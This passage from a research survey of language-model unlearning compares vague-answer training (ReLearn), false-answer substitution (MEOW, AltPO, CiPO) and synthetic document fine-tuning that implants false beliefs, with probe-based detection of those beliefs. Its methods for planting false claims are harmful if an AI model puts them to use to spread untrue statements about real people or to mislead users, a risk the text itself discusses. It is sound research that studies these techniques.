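Three volunteers also rated answers without knowing which model had written them. ReLearn scored 4.30 out of 5 for forgetting, 4.72 for relevance and 4.90 for fluency. NPO scored 4.82, 1.22 and 1.18. On the forgetting scale, 4 meant that an answer didn't explicitly mention the sensitive knowledge, and 5 meant that it didn't refer to it at all. A score of 4.30 fits answers like the one about a European city.

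ReLearn hardly changed the model's general abilities. Accuracy fell from 45.2% to 44.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and rose from 19.0% to 19.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Cong and colleagues later compared their own method with several others, including ReLearn. They trained all the fine-tuning methods under a common protocol where possible, so ReLearn may not have had its best settings. They also describe ReLearn as training on "synthesized alternative facts", which sounds more like false answers than vague ones. If their version did use false answers, we can learn little from their results about how well vague answers work.

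### What happens between the layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can convert the activations at any layer into a prediction of the next token. Xu and colleagues did this for the prompt "Carlos Rivera's mailing address is". In the original model, the layers produced general words such as "address" and "location", as well as "Colomb", which comes from the end of the correct answer. In the ReLearn model, the middle and later layers produced "located", "address" and "Carlos", but not the answer.

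With NPO, "address" appeared before the 20th layer, and after that the layers just repeated "at". Predictions in the original and ReLearn models moved gradually towards the final output, while those of the suppressed models changed abruptly. This suggests that suppression left the early processing of the question fairly intact but disrupted the later layers.

Xu and colleagues also traced which connections inside the models contributed most to the output. Models trained with ReLearn had fewer strong connections to sensitive entities. Those trained with gradient ascent and NPO had stronger connections for particular question patterns, such as "How does ... background ...?", which suggests that suppression partly depended on how the questions were worded.

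These are illustrations from a few prompts, and the suppressed models used an extra technique that concentrates large updates on the most relevant weights. On KnowUnDo, this technique reduced NPO's retention from 0.45 to 0.26, so the model in the comparison was more damaged than the one behind the best NPO result in the table. The layer predictions also cover only the next token. A model about to begin a vague phrase is unlikely to predict "Colomb" at that point, even if it could still recall the address in another context.

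### What caused the improvement

Xu and colleagues credit ReLearn's results to training on positive targets instead of suppressing old ones. But ReLearn also differs from the competing methods in using four versions of every question, adding general data, and combining two protections for the retain set, where each competing method uses only one of them. The suppression methods train on the original forget set, and Xu and colleagues report no run that gave those methods the augmented questions or the general data.

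An earlier experiment seems to show that more data wouldn't have helped. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called ULD, which trains a small assistant model to remember the forget set, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's at each token prediction. *Who's Harry Potter?* uses a reinforced model in a similar way, but does the subtraction only once, to make training labels.

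For a fair comparison, Ji and colleagues gave the competing methods the same augmented data that the assistant trained on. With this data, the utility of NPO with a KL penalty fell from 0.32 to 0.08 on TOFU with 20 authors to forget, and its forget quality fell from 0.07 to 0.0001.

However, the augmented data consisted of paraphrases of the forget set and altered versions with wrong facts, and the altered versions went into the retain set. This makes sense for the ULD assistant, which is meant to have no knowledge of the retain set, including the wrong facts. It probably creates a conflict for NPO, because the retain set now includes text about the authors to be forgotten. The KL penalty would then protect some of the predictions that the rest of the loss suppresses.

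Ji and colleagues tested paraphrases and wrong facts separately for their own method. Adding only paraphrases raised forget quality from almost zero to 0.51, and adding only wrong facts raised utility from 0.53 to 0.63. For NPO, they compared only using both with using neither, so we can't tell whether paraphrases caused the drop to 0.08.

In a later study, *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found that paraphrases alone did not harm NPO. They had Llama 3.1 (8B) rephrase the TOFU items it was going to forget and added the paraphrases to the forget set. This brought small but consistent improvements. With 20 authors to forget, NPO's forget quality rose from 0.09 to 0.14 and its utility from 0.61 to 0.62. With 10 authors, forget quality rose from 0.04 to 0.10 and utility stayed at 0.58.

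In *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the text to be forgotten with rewrites. When they used NPO to remove the Harry Potter novels from a 7-billion-parameter model, the model forgot them roughly as well with the rewrites as with the original text. Its score on knowledge it should have kept fell from 66.9 to 50.7 with the rewrites and to 57.2 with the original text.

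A similar test used RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations towards random values when it processes dangerous biology texts. Rewriting the texts hardly changed how much the model forgot or how much general knowledge it kept. But when the unlearned models were asked to continue a passage about viruses used in gene delivery, they mostly produced line breaks and punctuation, whichever version of the texts they were trained on.

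I think the fluency comes mainly from the positive targets, because rewording the forget set doesn't give a suppression method any sensible answers to train on. The question variants probably help the forgetting extend to new wordings. The cause of the better retention is much less clear, since the general data and the double protection of the retain set could explain a good part of it.

Xu and colleagues also applied ReLearn to a model that NPO had reduced to gibberish, and the result fits this reading but doesn't prove it. The model's language and retention recovered considerably, and the amount it had forgotten stayed about the same, though retention remained lower than with ReLearn alone. General data and ordinary training on the retain set might have repaired much of the damage without any vague answers. A better test would add ReLearn's question variants, general data and retain penalties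 to NPO, and separately train ReLearn with only the original questions.

### Whether the competing methods had already collapsed

Most of the suppressed models in ReLearn's comparison had collapsed. Their fluency scores were close to 1, which means they weren't producing sentences, and NPO's average perplexity on TOFU was over ten million. Comparing ReLearn with collapsed models makes the contrast look as large as possible. When Yüce and colleagues tuned NPO carefully, it left general fluency intact, though its forgetting was incomplete.

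Learning rate, the size of each training step, greatly affects how much a method unlearns. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) varied it on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with ten TOFU authors to remove. At 0.00001, the competing methods unlearned too little to match the retrained model on a test of whether the forget set had been in the training data. At 0.00005, all but one went well past the retrained model's result.

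Xu and colleagues tried four learning rates for the suppression methods and reported results for the one that best balanced forgetting, retention and language quality. But they tried nothing between 0.00001 and 0.0001, where most methods in the other study went from too weak to too strong. The comparison is only suggestive, because useful learning rates depend on the model and the kind of training. Xu and colleagues used LoRA, which usually needs higher rates. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also used 0.0001 for LoRA on TOFU, but only 0.000005 when training all the weights with NPO. Xu and colleagues selected 0.0003 for NPO with the retain loss on TOFU, thirty times the rate they used for ReLearn.

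Other researchers damaged their models less. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), gradient ascent and NPO with retain penalties kept a word overlap of 82% to 87% with the correct answers on TOFU's retain set, while overlap with the old answers on the forget set fell to between 42% and 46%. That forget-set overlap may be about right, because Ji and colleagues' stand-in for the retrained model, which hadn't trained on those authors, scored 38% to 40%. In Xu and colleagues' test, ReLearn scored 29% and NPO with the retain loss scored 1%. By this measure, both removed more than retraining would, but ReLearn was much closer.

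The fairest way to compare unlearning methods is to use models that have forgotten about the same amount. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does this for two other methods by saving the model after every pass over the data and comparing versions with nearly identical accuracy on the forgotten knowledge. Xu and colleagues similarly plotted forgetting against retention for a series of saved models on KnowUnDo. None of the suppression methods reached ReLearn's combination of forgetting and retention.

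On KnowUnDo, NPO with the KL penalty still wrote fluently and forgot slightly less than ReLearn, but its retention was only 0.35. ReLearn's advantage in retention is therefore not limited to comparisons with models that write gibberish. The advantage could still come from the ordinary loss on the retain set, which ReLearn has and this version of NPO lacks.

### A style or a replacement?

The vague answers use similar stock phrases, such as "the individual in question", "appropriate channels" and "established communication channels", whoever the question is about. A model could learn when to use these phrases without replacing the old fact, as it can with refusal training. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) argues that learning an "I don't know" template doesn't eliminate the original knowledge.

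KnowUnDo provides some evidence that the model learns more than a blanket response to questions about certain people. After training, it could still name Marco Rossi's award and the prize he had been nominated for. So it had learned to be vague about some kinds of facts and precise about others, even for authors whose private details it was supposed to forget. But it could also have done this by learning a rule such as "be vague about contact details and family", which needn't remove any particular address from the model.

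### Who should write the answers

The developer has to give the generator an old fact so that it can keep that fact out of a vague answer. For a real deletion request, this would mean giving someone's private details to a second model, and possibly to the company that runs it. The model due for unlearning could write the vague answers instead, since it has already learned the facts.

*From Domains to Instances* argues that this also produces better data. Its method, BiForget, has the target model write the text for the forget set. The paper shows theoretically that the closer the synthetic text is to the real training text, the closer the resulting weight updates are to the ideal ones. Because the target learned from the real data, the paper assumes, without proof, that its text is closer than another model's.

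The experiments partly support the assumption. The researchers measured how far each generator's text was from the topic on a two-dimensional map of meanings. For Harry Potter, the target model's text was closer, at 14.9, than text from Llama 3 (8B), at 18.0, or the larger Qwen2.5 (14B), at 19.7. For cybersecurity, which the target knew less well, its text was farther from the topic, at 49.4, than the official dataset, at 9.0. Forgetting was also somewhat weaker there with the target's own text.

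This evidence concerns writing text for suppression, which is a different task from writing vague answers. A generator that receives the old answer in its prompt has to recognize and omit the revealing details, but it doesn't need to know the subject. A large model like DeepSeek-V3 probably does this better than a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, though DeepSeek-V3 still left in the hint about the format of Marquez's email address.

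Some commercial generators also add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in word choice that helps identify machine-written text. Wang and colleagues found that weak watermarks in the forget set had little effect on suppression, while strong ones made it less effective. Substitution might be more sensitive to watermarks, because it trains the model to imitate the generator's text and could teach it the pattern too.

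## False answers as substitutes

A false answer replaces the old fact with a specific, plausible claim that is untrue. In TOFU, the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa has a civil engineer father and an unemployed mother. A false answer might make the father a florist and the mother a chef. A vague answer would mention only their varied backgrounds, and a refusal would be "I don't know." False answers also differ from random labels, a method that Mekala and colleagues trace to early work on making image classifiers forget pictures. The equivalent for a language model would be the answer to a different question, such as a book title, which is specific and untrue but not plausible.

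### The argument for a plausible guess

The retrained model would probably guess if asked about the forget set, so training a model on plausible false answers should bring it close to the retrained one. This training should also change the weights only slightly, because a false answer can keep most of the wording of the true one. A wrong but sensible reply also doesn't reveal that the developer has removed something, whereas gibberish or repeated refusals might.

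On TOFU, the retrained model does guess. Mekala and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to their own answers about the removed authors. It averaged 0.99 for the model that had learned about those authors and 0.89 for the stand-in for the retrained model, which hadn't. When Gu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MEOW*, asked the stand-in whether the invented author Moshe Ben-David had written any non-fiction, it credited him with a work on the background of the biblical narrative.

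But the stand-in model had just trained on thousands of confident answers about other invented authors, which probably taught it to answer any question of this kind. Chat models often decline questions about obscure real people, so the premise is much more likely to hold for TOFU than for real deletion requests. Even a model that guesses spreads probability over many answers, and training on a single false answer concentrates that probability on one of them.

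The claim about small changes follows from the update rule for cross-entropy training, which hardly moves the logits where the model already confidently predicts the target word. If the false answer begins like the true one, training changes little before the word "florist". An "I don't know" response differs from the true answer starting at the first word.

Nobody seems to have measured the size of the weight changes directly. The indirect evidence on TOFU is favorable, since Mekala and colleagues' method preserved the model's utility better than a similar method that trained on refusals. However, the training included a retain loss, and the model had learned the facts in a brief fine-tuning. On real public figures, Ye and colleagues found that false answers damaged unrelated knowledge more than suppression or refusals did.

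### Choosing falsehoods by familiarity

Gu and colleagues distinguish "hard" unlearning, where the model gives blank, stock or nonsensical replies, from "soft" unlearning, where it gives wrong but understandable ones. They prefer the soft kind because they think the hard kind would spoil a general-purpose chatbot for its users. Their method, MEOW, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a question and its old answer and writes several "inverted facts", meaning answers that contradict the old one.
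2. A score called MEMO measures how familiar each inverted fact is to the model.
3. The method keeps a few of the inverted facts with either the highest or the lowest scores.
4. The model trains on these with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and no retain set.

To calculate MEMO, the method cuts an answer off at evenly spaced points. At each point, it gives the model the question and the part of the answer before the cut, then counts how many words the model's continuation shares with the rest of the answer. The score is the average over all the cuts. A high score for a false answer means that the model, given only the question and the beginning of the answer, writes something close to the rest.

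The researchers justify using several inverted facts by analogy with information overload in people. They expect a model trained on many contradictory claims to hesitate and abandon its original belief. A simpler explanation is that when the training data contains three different answers to one question, the loss is lowest if the model divides its probability among them. Averaging over substitute names makes a model less certain in the same way.

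With 20 TOFU authors to forget, MEOW reached a forget quality of 0.63 on Llama-2-7B-chat, while utility fell from 0.62 to 0.51. The best NPO baseline in the paper had a forget quality of 0.29 and a utility of 0.53, even though it used retain data. But Gu and colleagues took their Llama 2 baselines from an earlier paper. Mekala and colleagues tuned NPO themselves and got a forget quality of 0.68 and a utility of 0.64, both higher than MEOW's.

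The familiarity score seems to matter less than the false answers. With randomly selected inverted facts, forget quality was 0.76 for two authors, 0.71 for ten and 0.59 for twenty. With MEMO, it was 0.99, 0.87 and 0.63. Forget quality is a p-value, and all six results are well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the differences between them are weak evidence of a closer match to the retrained model.

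The best selection rule also varied by model. Llama 2 did best with the most familiar inverted facts and Phi-1.5 with the least familiar, and the number kept per question ranged from two to six. Gu and colleagues suggest that the best choice depends on how strongly each model memorizes. A developer without a retrained model for comparison would have trouble choosing these settings.

### Raising the new answer and lowering the old one

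Training on false answers lowers the probability of the old answer only indirectly. Alternate preference optimization (AltPO), from Mekala and colleagues, also lowers it directly. The false answers are generated by the same model that will undergo unlearning, using a prompt that contains the question and the old answer, followed by a request for another version "with some alternate plausible facts that change answer details."

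For a question x with old answer y and false answer ã, AltPO minimizes

−(2/β) · log σ( β · log[ p(ã|x) / p₀(ã|x) ] − β · log[ p(y|x) / p₀(y|x) ] ),

averaged over the false answers, plus a weighted ordinary loss on the retain set. As in NPO, p₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a setting. This is direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that developers normally use to teach a model which of two replies is better. Without the term for ã, it becomes NPO.

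Let m be the difference between the two log ratios, which measures how far the false answer has gained on the old one. Each training step raises log p(ã|x) and lowers log p(y|x) with the same weight, 2σ(−βm). The weight is 1 at the start and shrinks towards zero as m grows, so the updates weaken, as they do in NPO.

The pairing also solves part of the "my name is" problem. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If both answers begin "The parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa are", those tokens contribute equally to both sums and cancel. The loss therefore pushes probabilities up or down only from the first word that differs. Words the answers share after that point don't cancel exactly, because they follow different text.

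### Five alternatives per question

Mekala and colleagues recognize that a model trained on only one false answer per question could learn to repeat it confidently, which would be a source of misinformation. They therefore sample five false answers per question by default. To keep the amount of computation equal, they train the model on this larger dataset for two passes instead of ten. They tested different numbers of false answers with 20 authors to forget, and measured confidence as the average probability the model gives to its own replies about those authors.

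| False answers per question | Forget quality | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Stand-in for the retrained model | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The model's confidence falls steadily as the number of false answers rises. With one false answer, its confidence is closest to the stand-in's, but forget quality is lowest. Using more than one therefore brings the model closer to the retrained model in forget quality but not in confidence.

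The five alternatives are sometimes similar. In the paper's example about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents, two are identical, and in three, one parent is a chef. Four of the five answers about how another author's parents influenced his work focus on painting and writing. A model that already knows the true answer may also include some of it in the alternatives.

Mekala and colleagues tested this by having a copy of Llama 2 that had never seen TOFU write the false answers. With five answers per question, forget quality was 0.71, about the same as when the model wrote its own. With only one, it was 0.44, compared with 0.06 for self-written answers. The self-written answers may have stayed too close to the truth, though Mekala and colleagues don't examine the cause.

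### What AltPO's scores measure

The main results for Llama-2-7B-chat, again with 20 authors to forget, are as follows.

| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible replies | Text quality match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| Stand-in for the retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| DPO with refusals | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
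| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Forget quality and utility come from TOFU. Neither covers what the model writes about authors it was meant to forget, so Mekala and colleagues added the other two measures.

To measure the share of sensible replies, called forget utility, GPT-4o mini scores each answer about a removed author 1 if it is coherent and consistent with the question, and 0 otherwise. An answer that changes the author's name scores 0, while a coherent refusal scores 1. The original model scores 1.00 while stating all the old facts, so this measure doesn't detect forgetting. For the last column, a small classifier estimates how likely each reply is to be gibberish, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares these estimates with those for the stand-in's replies.

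AltPO and NPO both pass the forget quality test, and AltPO's score isn't meaningfully better, given its standard deviation of 0.10 over three runs. The models differ clearly in what they write about removed authors. When asked about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, the NPO model produced a string of word fragments. On a similar question, the AltPO model described her father as a well-known actor and her mother as a military officer. Mekala and colleagues report that AltPO never produced nonsense and that its failures were mostly small changes to names.

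The size of this advantage is less certain. In another table, the same paper gives NPO a score of 0.52 for sensible replies and doesn't explain the difference from 0.20. With only two authors to forget, NPO scored 0.65 and AltPO 0.83, while training on refusals scored a perfect 1.00. On the newer Llama 3.2 (3B), 86% of AltPO's replies were still sensible, but the text quality test distinguished the model from the stand-in (p = 0.00003).

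Forget quality may also favor this kind of method. It depends on the probabilities of false answers relative to the true one, and AltPO trains the model to make false answers more likely and the true one less likely. The test uses different false answers from those in training, but they answer the same questions.

### Which half of the loss does the forgetting

Mekala and colleagues removed parts of the loss to find out what each contributes.

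| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Utility | Sensible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the old answer only (NPO) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Raise false answers only, cross-entropy | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Raise false answers only, preference loss | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Raise false answers, gradient ascent on the old one | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Both in one preference loss (AltPO) | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

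Lowering the probability of the old answer accounts for nearly all the forgetting that the test detects. Raising the probability of false answers keeps the replies sensible but leaves the model almost as far from the stand-in as before. The method in the fourth row does both, but its gradient ascent loss has no lower bound, and half of its replies stop making sense despite the good substitute.

Raising the probability of a false answer might not be enough to remove the old fact. Suppose the model gives "engineer", the true answer, a probability of 0.98, "florist" 0.01 and "dentist" 0.001, with the rest spread over many other words. Training towards "florist" raises its logit and lowers that of "engineer" by similar amounts. By the time "florist" reaches 0.98, "engineer" has fallen to about 0.01, and the training has almost stopped. But "engineer" is still more than ten times as likely as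 "dentist", which was not used in training, so a test that compares the true answer with other wrong ones can still detect the old fact.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by tracking how updates affect the model. It describes training on new answers as overwriting the old ones rather than erasing them, and finds that this removes the targeted knowledge only early in training.

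MEOW is hard to reconcile with this result. It only raises the probability of false answers, using the ordinary loss, yet it passed the forget-quality test on the same model and the same 20 authors. One possible reason is that MEOW changed the model more. Its utility fell by 0.11, while the comparable version of AltPO lost no utility and forgot almost nothing. A retain loss might also have limited forgetting in Mekala and colleagues' experiment. The false answers differed too, since GPT-4 wrote MEOW's. Nobody appears to have run the two methods with the same false answers and the same retain data, so the ablation shows only that the negative term matters in AltPO's setup.

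### Replacing the reasoning as well

Some newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so changing only the answer leaves the old fact visible in the reasoning. Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, asked such a model when the novelist Daniel Defoe was born. The reasoning went back and forth between 1620, 1660 and 1670 and mentioned the correct year, 1660, several times before the model answered.

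CiPO replaces the reasoning and the answer together. It first builds one false example for each question:

1. The model writes a false answer that changes all the facts and is no longer than the original.
2. In a new prompt, the model reads the question with this false answer, which the prompt labels as the true one. It then writes confident reasoning that leads to it.

For example, the question might ask for the full name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The TOFU answer is Wei-Jun Chen, and the false one is Shun-Lin Kao. The new reasoning is written to look like a recollection of Kao, followed by a check that confirms his birth date. It also attributes two books to him, which the question didn't ask about.

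The model then trains on these examples for a few passes with the ordinary loss. After this warm-up, each round has two steps:

1. The current model answers every question in the forget set.
2. Training raises the probability of the false example y⁺ and lowers that of the model's latest response y⁻.

The main loss in the second step is

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log p(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log p(y⁻|x) − γ ),

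where |y| is the length of a response and γ is the margin by which the false one should win. Dividing by length stops long chains of reasoning from dominating. The formula has no p₀, because Li and colleagues didn't want to anchor the training to a model that still knows the old fact. The ordinary losses on the false examples and the retain set continue throughout.

Because the algorithm collects new responses in every round, it trains against the answers the model currently gives rather than ones it may have already stopped giving. However, it doesn't check whether a response contains the old fact. If the model starts making a different harmless guess, training suppresses that too and pushes the model back towards its one false answer. AltPO instead tries to keep the model from settling on one false answer among several.

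Li and colleagues tested CiPO on R-TOFU, a version of TOFU with added reasoning, using an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows the results for 20 authors. The two forgetting scores run from 0 to 1, and GSM8K measures accuracy on school mathematics problems.

| Method | Utility | Forgetting, answers | Forgetting, reasoning | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 62% |
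| Refusal in the answer only | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0% |
| Refusal after inconclusive reasoning | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0% |
| R²MU | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 57% |
| CiPO | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 59% |

In the second row, where only the final answer became a refusal, the reasoning still contained nearly everything the model was meant to forget. R²MU, which pushes the model's internal activations during reasoning towards random values, removed more from the reasoning than CiPO did, but it also reduced utility more.

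CiPO's scores of about 0.5 look modest partly because each combines several measures of similarity to the old text, and a fluent false answer shares words with the true one. The DeepSeek model's answers had a word overlap of 0.40 with the correct ones before it had learned anything about these authors. Word overlap is also an imperfect guide to what a model knows. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 models that had learned a set of facts with 30 that had not. A randomly chosen model from the first group had a higher overlap than one from the second only 79% of the time.

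The test on real people is easier to interpret because a language model judged whether each answer was correct. Li and colleagues selected 260 questions about public figures that the DeepSeek model had answered correctly twice, then trained it to forget half of them. Accuracy on that half fell from 80% to 32%, and the average leakage score for the reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.44. Accuracy on the other half rose slightly, from 79% to 81%. The method balanced forgetting and retention well, but the model still answered about a third of the questions it was meant to forget correctly, so the paper's claim of "completely removing knowledge" is too strong.

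Their ablations agree with AltPO's. The warm-up alone, which trains the model only on false examples and retain data, made it forget almost nothing. Removing the preference loss from the full method reduced forgetting the most, and using a fixed set of old responses instead of collecting new ones also reduced it greatly.

### False claims about real people

Nobody is harmed if a model gives an invented author the wrong parents, but using false answers for a living person means deliberately training the model to say something untrue about them. A model retrained without the person's data might also make something up, but its guess would be accidental and might vary with the question. The developer knows the installed claim is false, and the model may repeat it to everyone who asks. Someone who asked a company to delete their details could reasonably object, and correcting the claim in public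 might mean disclosing the fact they wanted removed.

How serious a false answer is depends on the question. A wrong birthplace is often trivial, but if someone has no criminal record, the only false answer to "Does she have a criminal record?" is yes. If a person who committed a crime has asked to be forgotten, a false answer about who committed it names somebody else. CiPO's example about the author from Taipei has this form, since it assigns one person's birth date and birthplace to another name.

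Mekala and colleagues leave it to developers to decide whether an unlearned model should guess or say that it doesn't know. To limit misinformation, they suggest filtering out answers the model isn't confident about. This filter may catch few false answers, because with five alternatives the model still gave its replies an average probability of 0.78. CiPO makes the problem worse by training the model to write that it has double-checked the false claim, which gives a user who reads the reasoning more reason to believe it.

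Ye and colleagues add that anyone who can change facts this way could also suppress true public information. Their experiments suggest the harm may extend beyond the targets, because training on false answers made models hallucinate more on unrelated subjects. Gu and colleagues likewise list more hallucination as a possible drawback of MEOW.

These objections have much less force when the forget set is about fictional characters, and false answers may be a reasonable choice there.

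## Substitute documents and whole fields of knowledge

Training on false answers uses questions and replies, but models learn most facts from ordinary documents, many of which mention them only in passing. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. The developer chooses a claim, has a language model write thousands of varied documents that treat it as true, and trains the target model on them as if they were more pretraining text.

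Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe how they did this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One of their test subjects was bad baking advice, such as setting the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers start with a "universe context", a detailed description of a world where the claim is true, and extract a list of key facts from it.
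2. For each key fact, a language model lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles.
3. It turns each type into more specific ideas and writes several documents for each idea.
4. It criticizes and rewrites every document to make it more realistic and consistent.
5. The target model trains on the documents with the ordinary loss for predicting the next token.

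Wang and colleagues usually used 40,000 synthetic documents per training run, though the number ranged from 10,000 to 80,000. More documents produced stronger belief in every model they tried. When they taught a model about recent news, synthetic documents worked about as well as the same number of tokens from real articles.

Consistency seems to matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues first reported that rewriting the drafts greatly strengthened belief, but then found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing those drafts. Some of the drafts contradicted the claim, and once they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly. In their strictest test, the model reads descriptions of both the true and the false version and decides which is more likely. By this measure, a million tokens of paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as a million tokens of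 varied documents.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Believe It or Not* that variety matters too, because it helps a claim influence answers to related questions. The two results are compatible, since paraphrases may be enough to make a model defend a claim when asked about it directly, but they provide little training in using the claim elsewhere.

### What it would mean to believe the substitute

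Whether language models have beliefs is debatable. Wang and colleagues use the word loosely, to mean behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM*, which replicates some of their results, argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs, so the main problem is how to measure them.

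Slocum and colleagues propose three criteria. The model should use the claim in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it, maintain the claim when challenged, and represent it internally as it does true claims. All three are relevant to unlearning. If a model repeats the substitute only when asked directly, the old fact can still influence everything else it writes.

They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with two simpler methods. The first was a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), using the most effective of 20 versions for each claim. The second was AlphaEdit, which makes targeted changes to the model's weights. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false version or the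 true one.

In the tests of indirect use, no question was about the claim itself. For the baking example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperatures. Models trained on synthetic documents or given a system prompt usually reasoned from the false claim, although the most absurd claims had less effect on practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to produce this effect. Some false beliefs affected distant topics. For example, a false law of gravity changed a model's estimate of the chances of finding planets around other stars.

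Training a smaller model on a false fact may change its other beliefs less precisely. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a 3-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly left unrelated beliefs alone, but its related beliefs didn't always change much. In unlearning, the smaller model's changes would damage other knowledge, while the larger model's unchanged beliefs could leave clues to the old fact.

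The difference between training on documents and prompting was much clearer when Slocum and colleagues challenged the false claims. They told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that took the claim for granted, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept the claims, except for some of the most absurd ones, while models that had only a system prompt often abandoned them. The researchers also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and found that no way of lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened its belief in them. They stopped at about 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself.

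Even so, a model can pass one of these tests and fail another. The model with the false law of gravity used an inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it identified the error when asked to criticize a text that stated this law, so it had evidently retained the correct one.

### Looking for the belief in the activations

For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They trained one kind on 200 general-knowledge questions to tell true statements from false ones. Except for the most absurd claims, it tended to classify the implanted claims as true and the original facts as false. But it gave similar results for claims that appeared only in a system prompt, and the models readily abandoned those claims when challenged. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model believes a claim.

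In a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B model. The test also included 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested them on the remaining topic. The table shows which false claims from synthetic documents the probes detected.

| Type of claim | Example | Detected as false |
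|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | All |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | All |

The result is less encouraging for unlearning than for belief in general. The claims in the first row contradict nothing in the training data, so there was no old knowledge to replace. If the four groups were the same size, the probes detected 12 of the 15 claims that contradicted something the model had learned.

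However, a probe's ability to detect an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up traces of this style. Slocum and colleagues included true implanted claims in the training data to prevent such shortcuts, but they acknowledge that some may remain.

### Why plausible claims take hold

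Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with their strictest measure, on which belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. This is probably because a minor news event appears in relatively few documents and little else depends on it, while the inverse square law of gravity appears in a huge number of texts and explains many other facts, such as the orbits of the planets. A model can work out the correct law by reasoning from those facts.

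Implausible claims also make the synthetic documents harder to write, because the universe context has to spell out their consequences. For an inverse cube law of gravity, for example, the context has to specify whether a year would still be the same length. Wherever it omits a consequence, the real-world facts still contradict the claim.

Part of the advantage of recent events comes from the choice of examples. Slocum and colleagues picked newsworthy events, which tended to be surprising, so the false versions in which the events hadn't happened seemed more plausible. The model often agreed with these versions even before it was trained on them.

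### Setting a belief in the prompt

Training on synthetic documents requires a separate run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false claims and kept 200 to 500 documents for each. During training, each document followed a tag containing its claim, so the model learned to write as if the tagged claim were true.

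They tested the model, a version of Qwen3-8B, on claims it hadn't trained on and measured the belief rate, which is the share of responses that act on the claim without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. These test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on claims from two public datasets.

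Sutradhar and Roger then compared this model with 25 others, each trained on 10,000 documents about one claim. The two approaches gave similar results on questions about a claim's consequences and on estimates that depended on it, except when the claim was about recent events. The single-claim models kept a belief more reliably when a question assumed the true version or the user pushed back. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the claim without mentioning the prompt narrowed this gap when the user pushed back, but didn't close it. The researchers point out that it also makes the belief rate less trustworthy, because the reward was so similar to the measure.

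The single-claim models lost much of the original model's ability to tell fact from fiction when answering questions about whether things like Hogwarts or an invented mineral were real, while the prompt-based model kept most of it.

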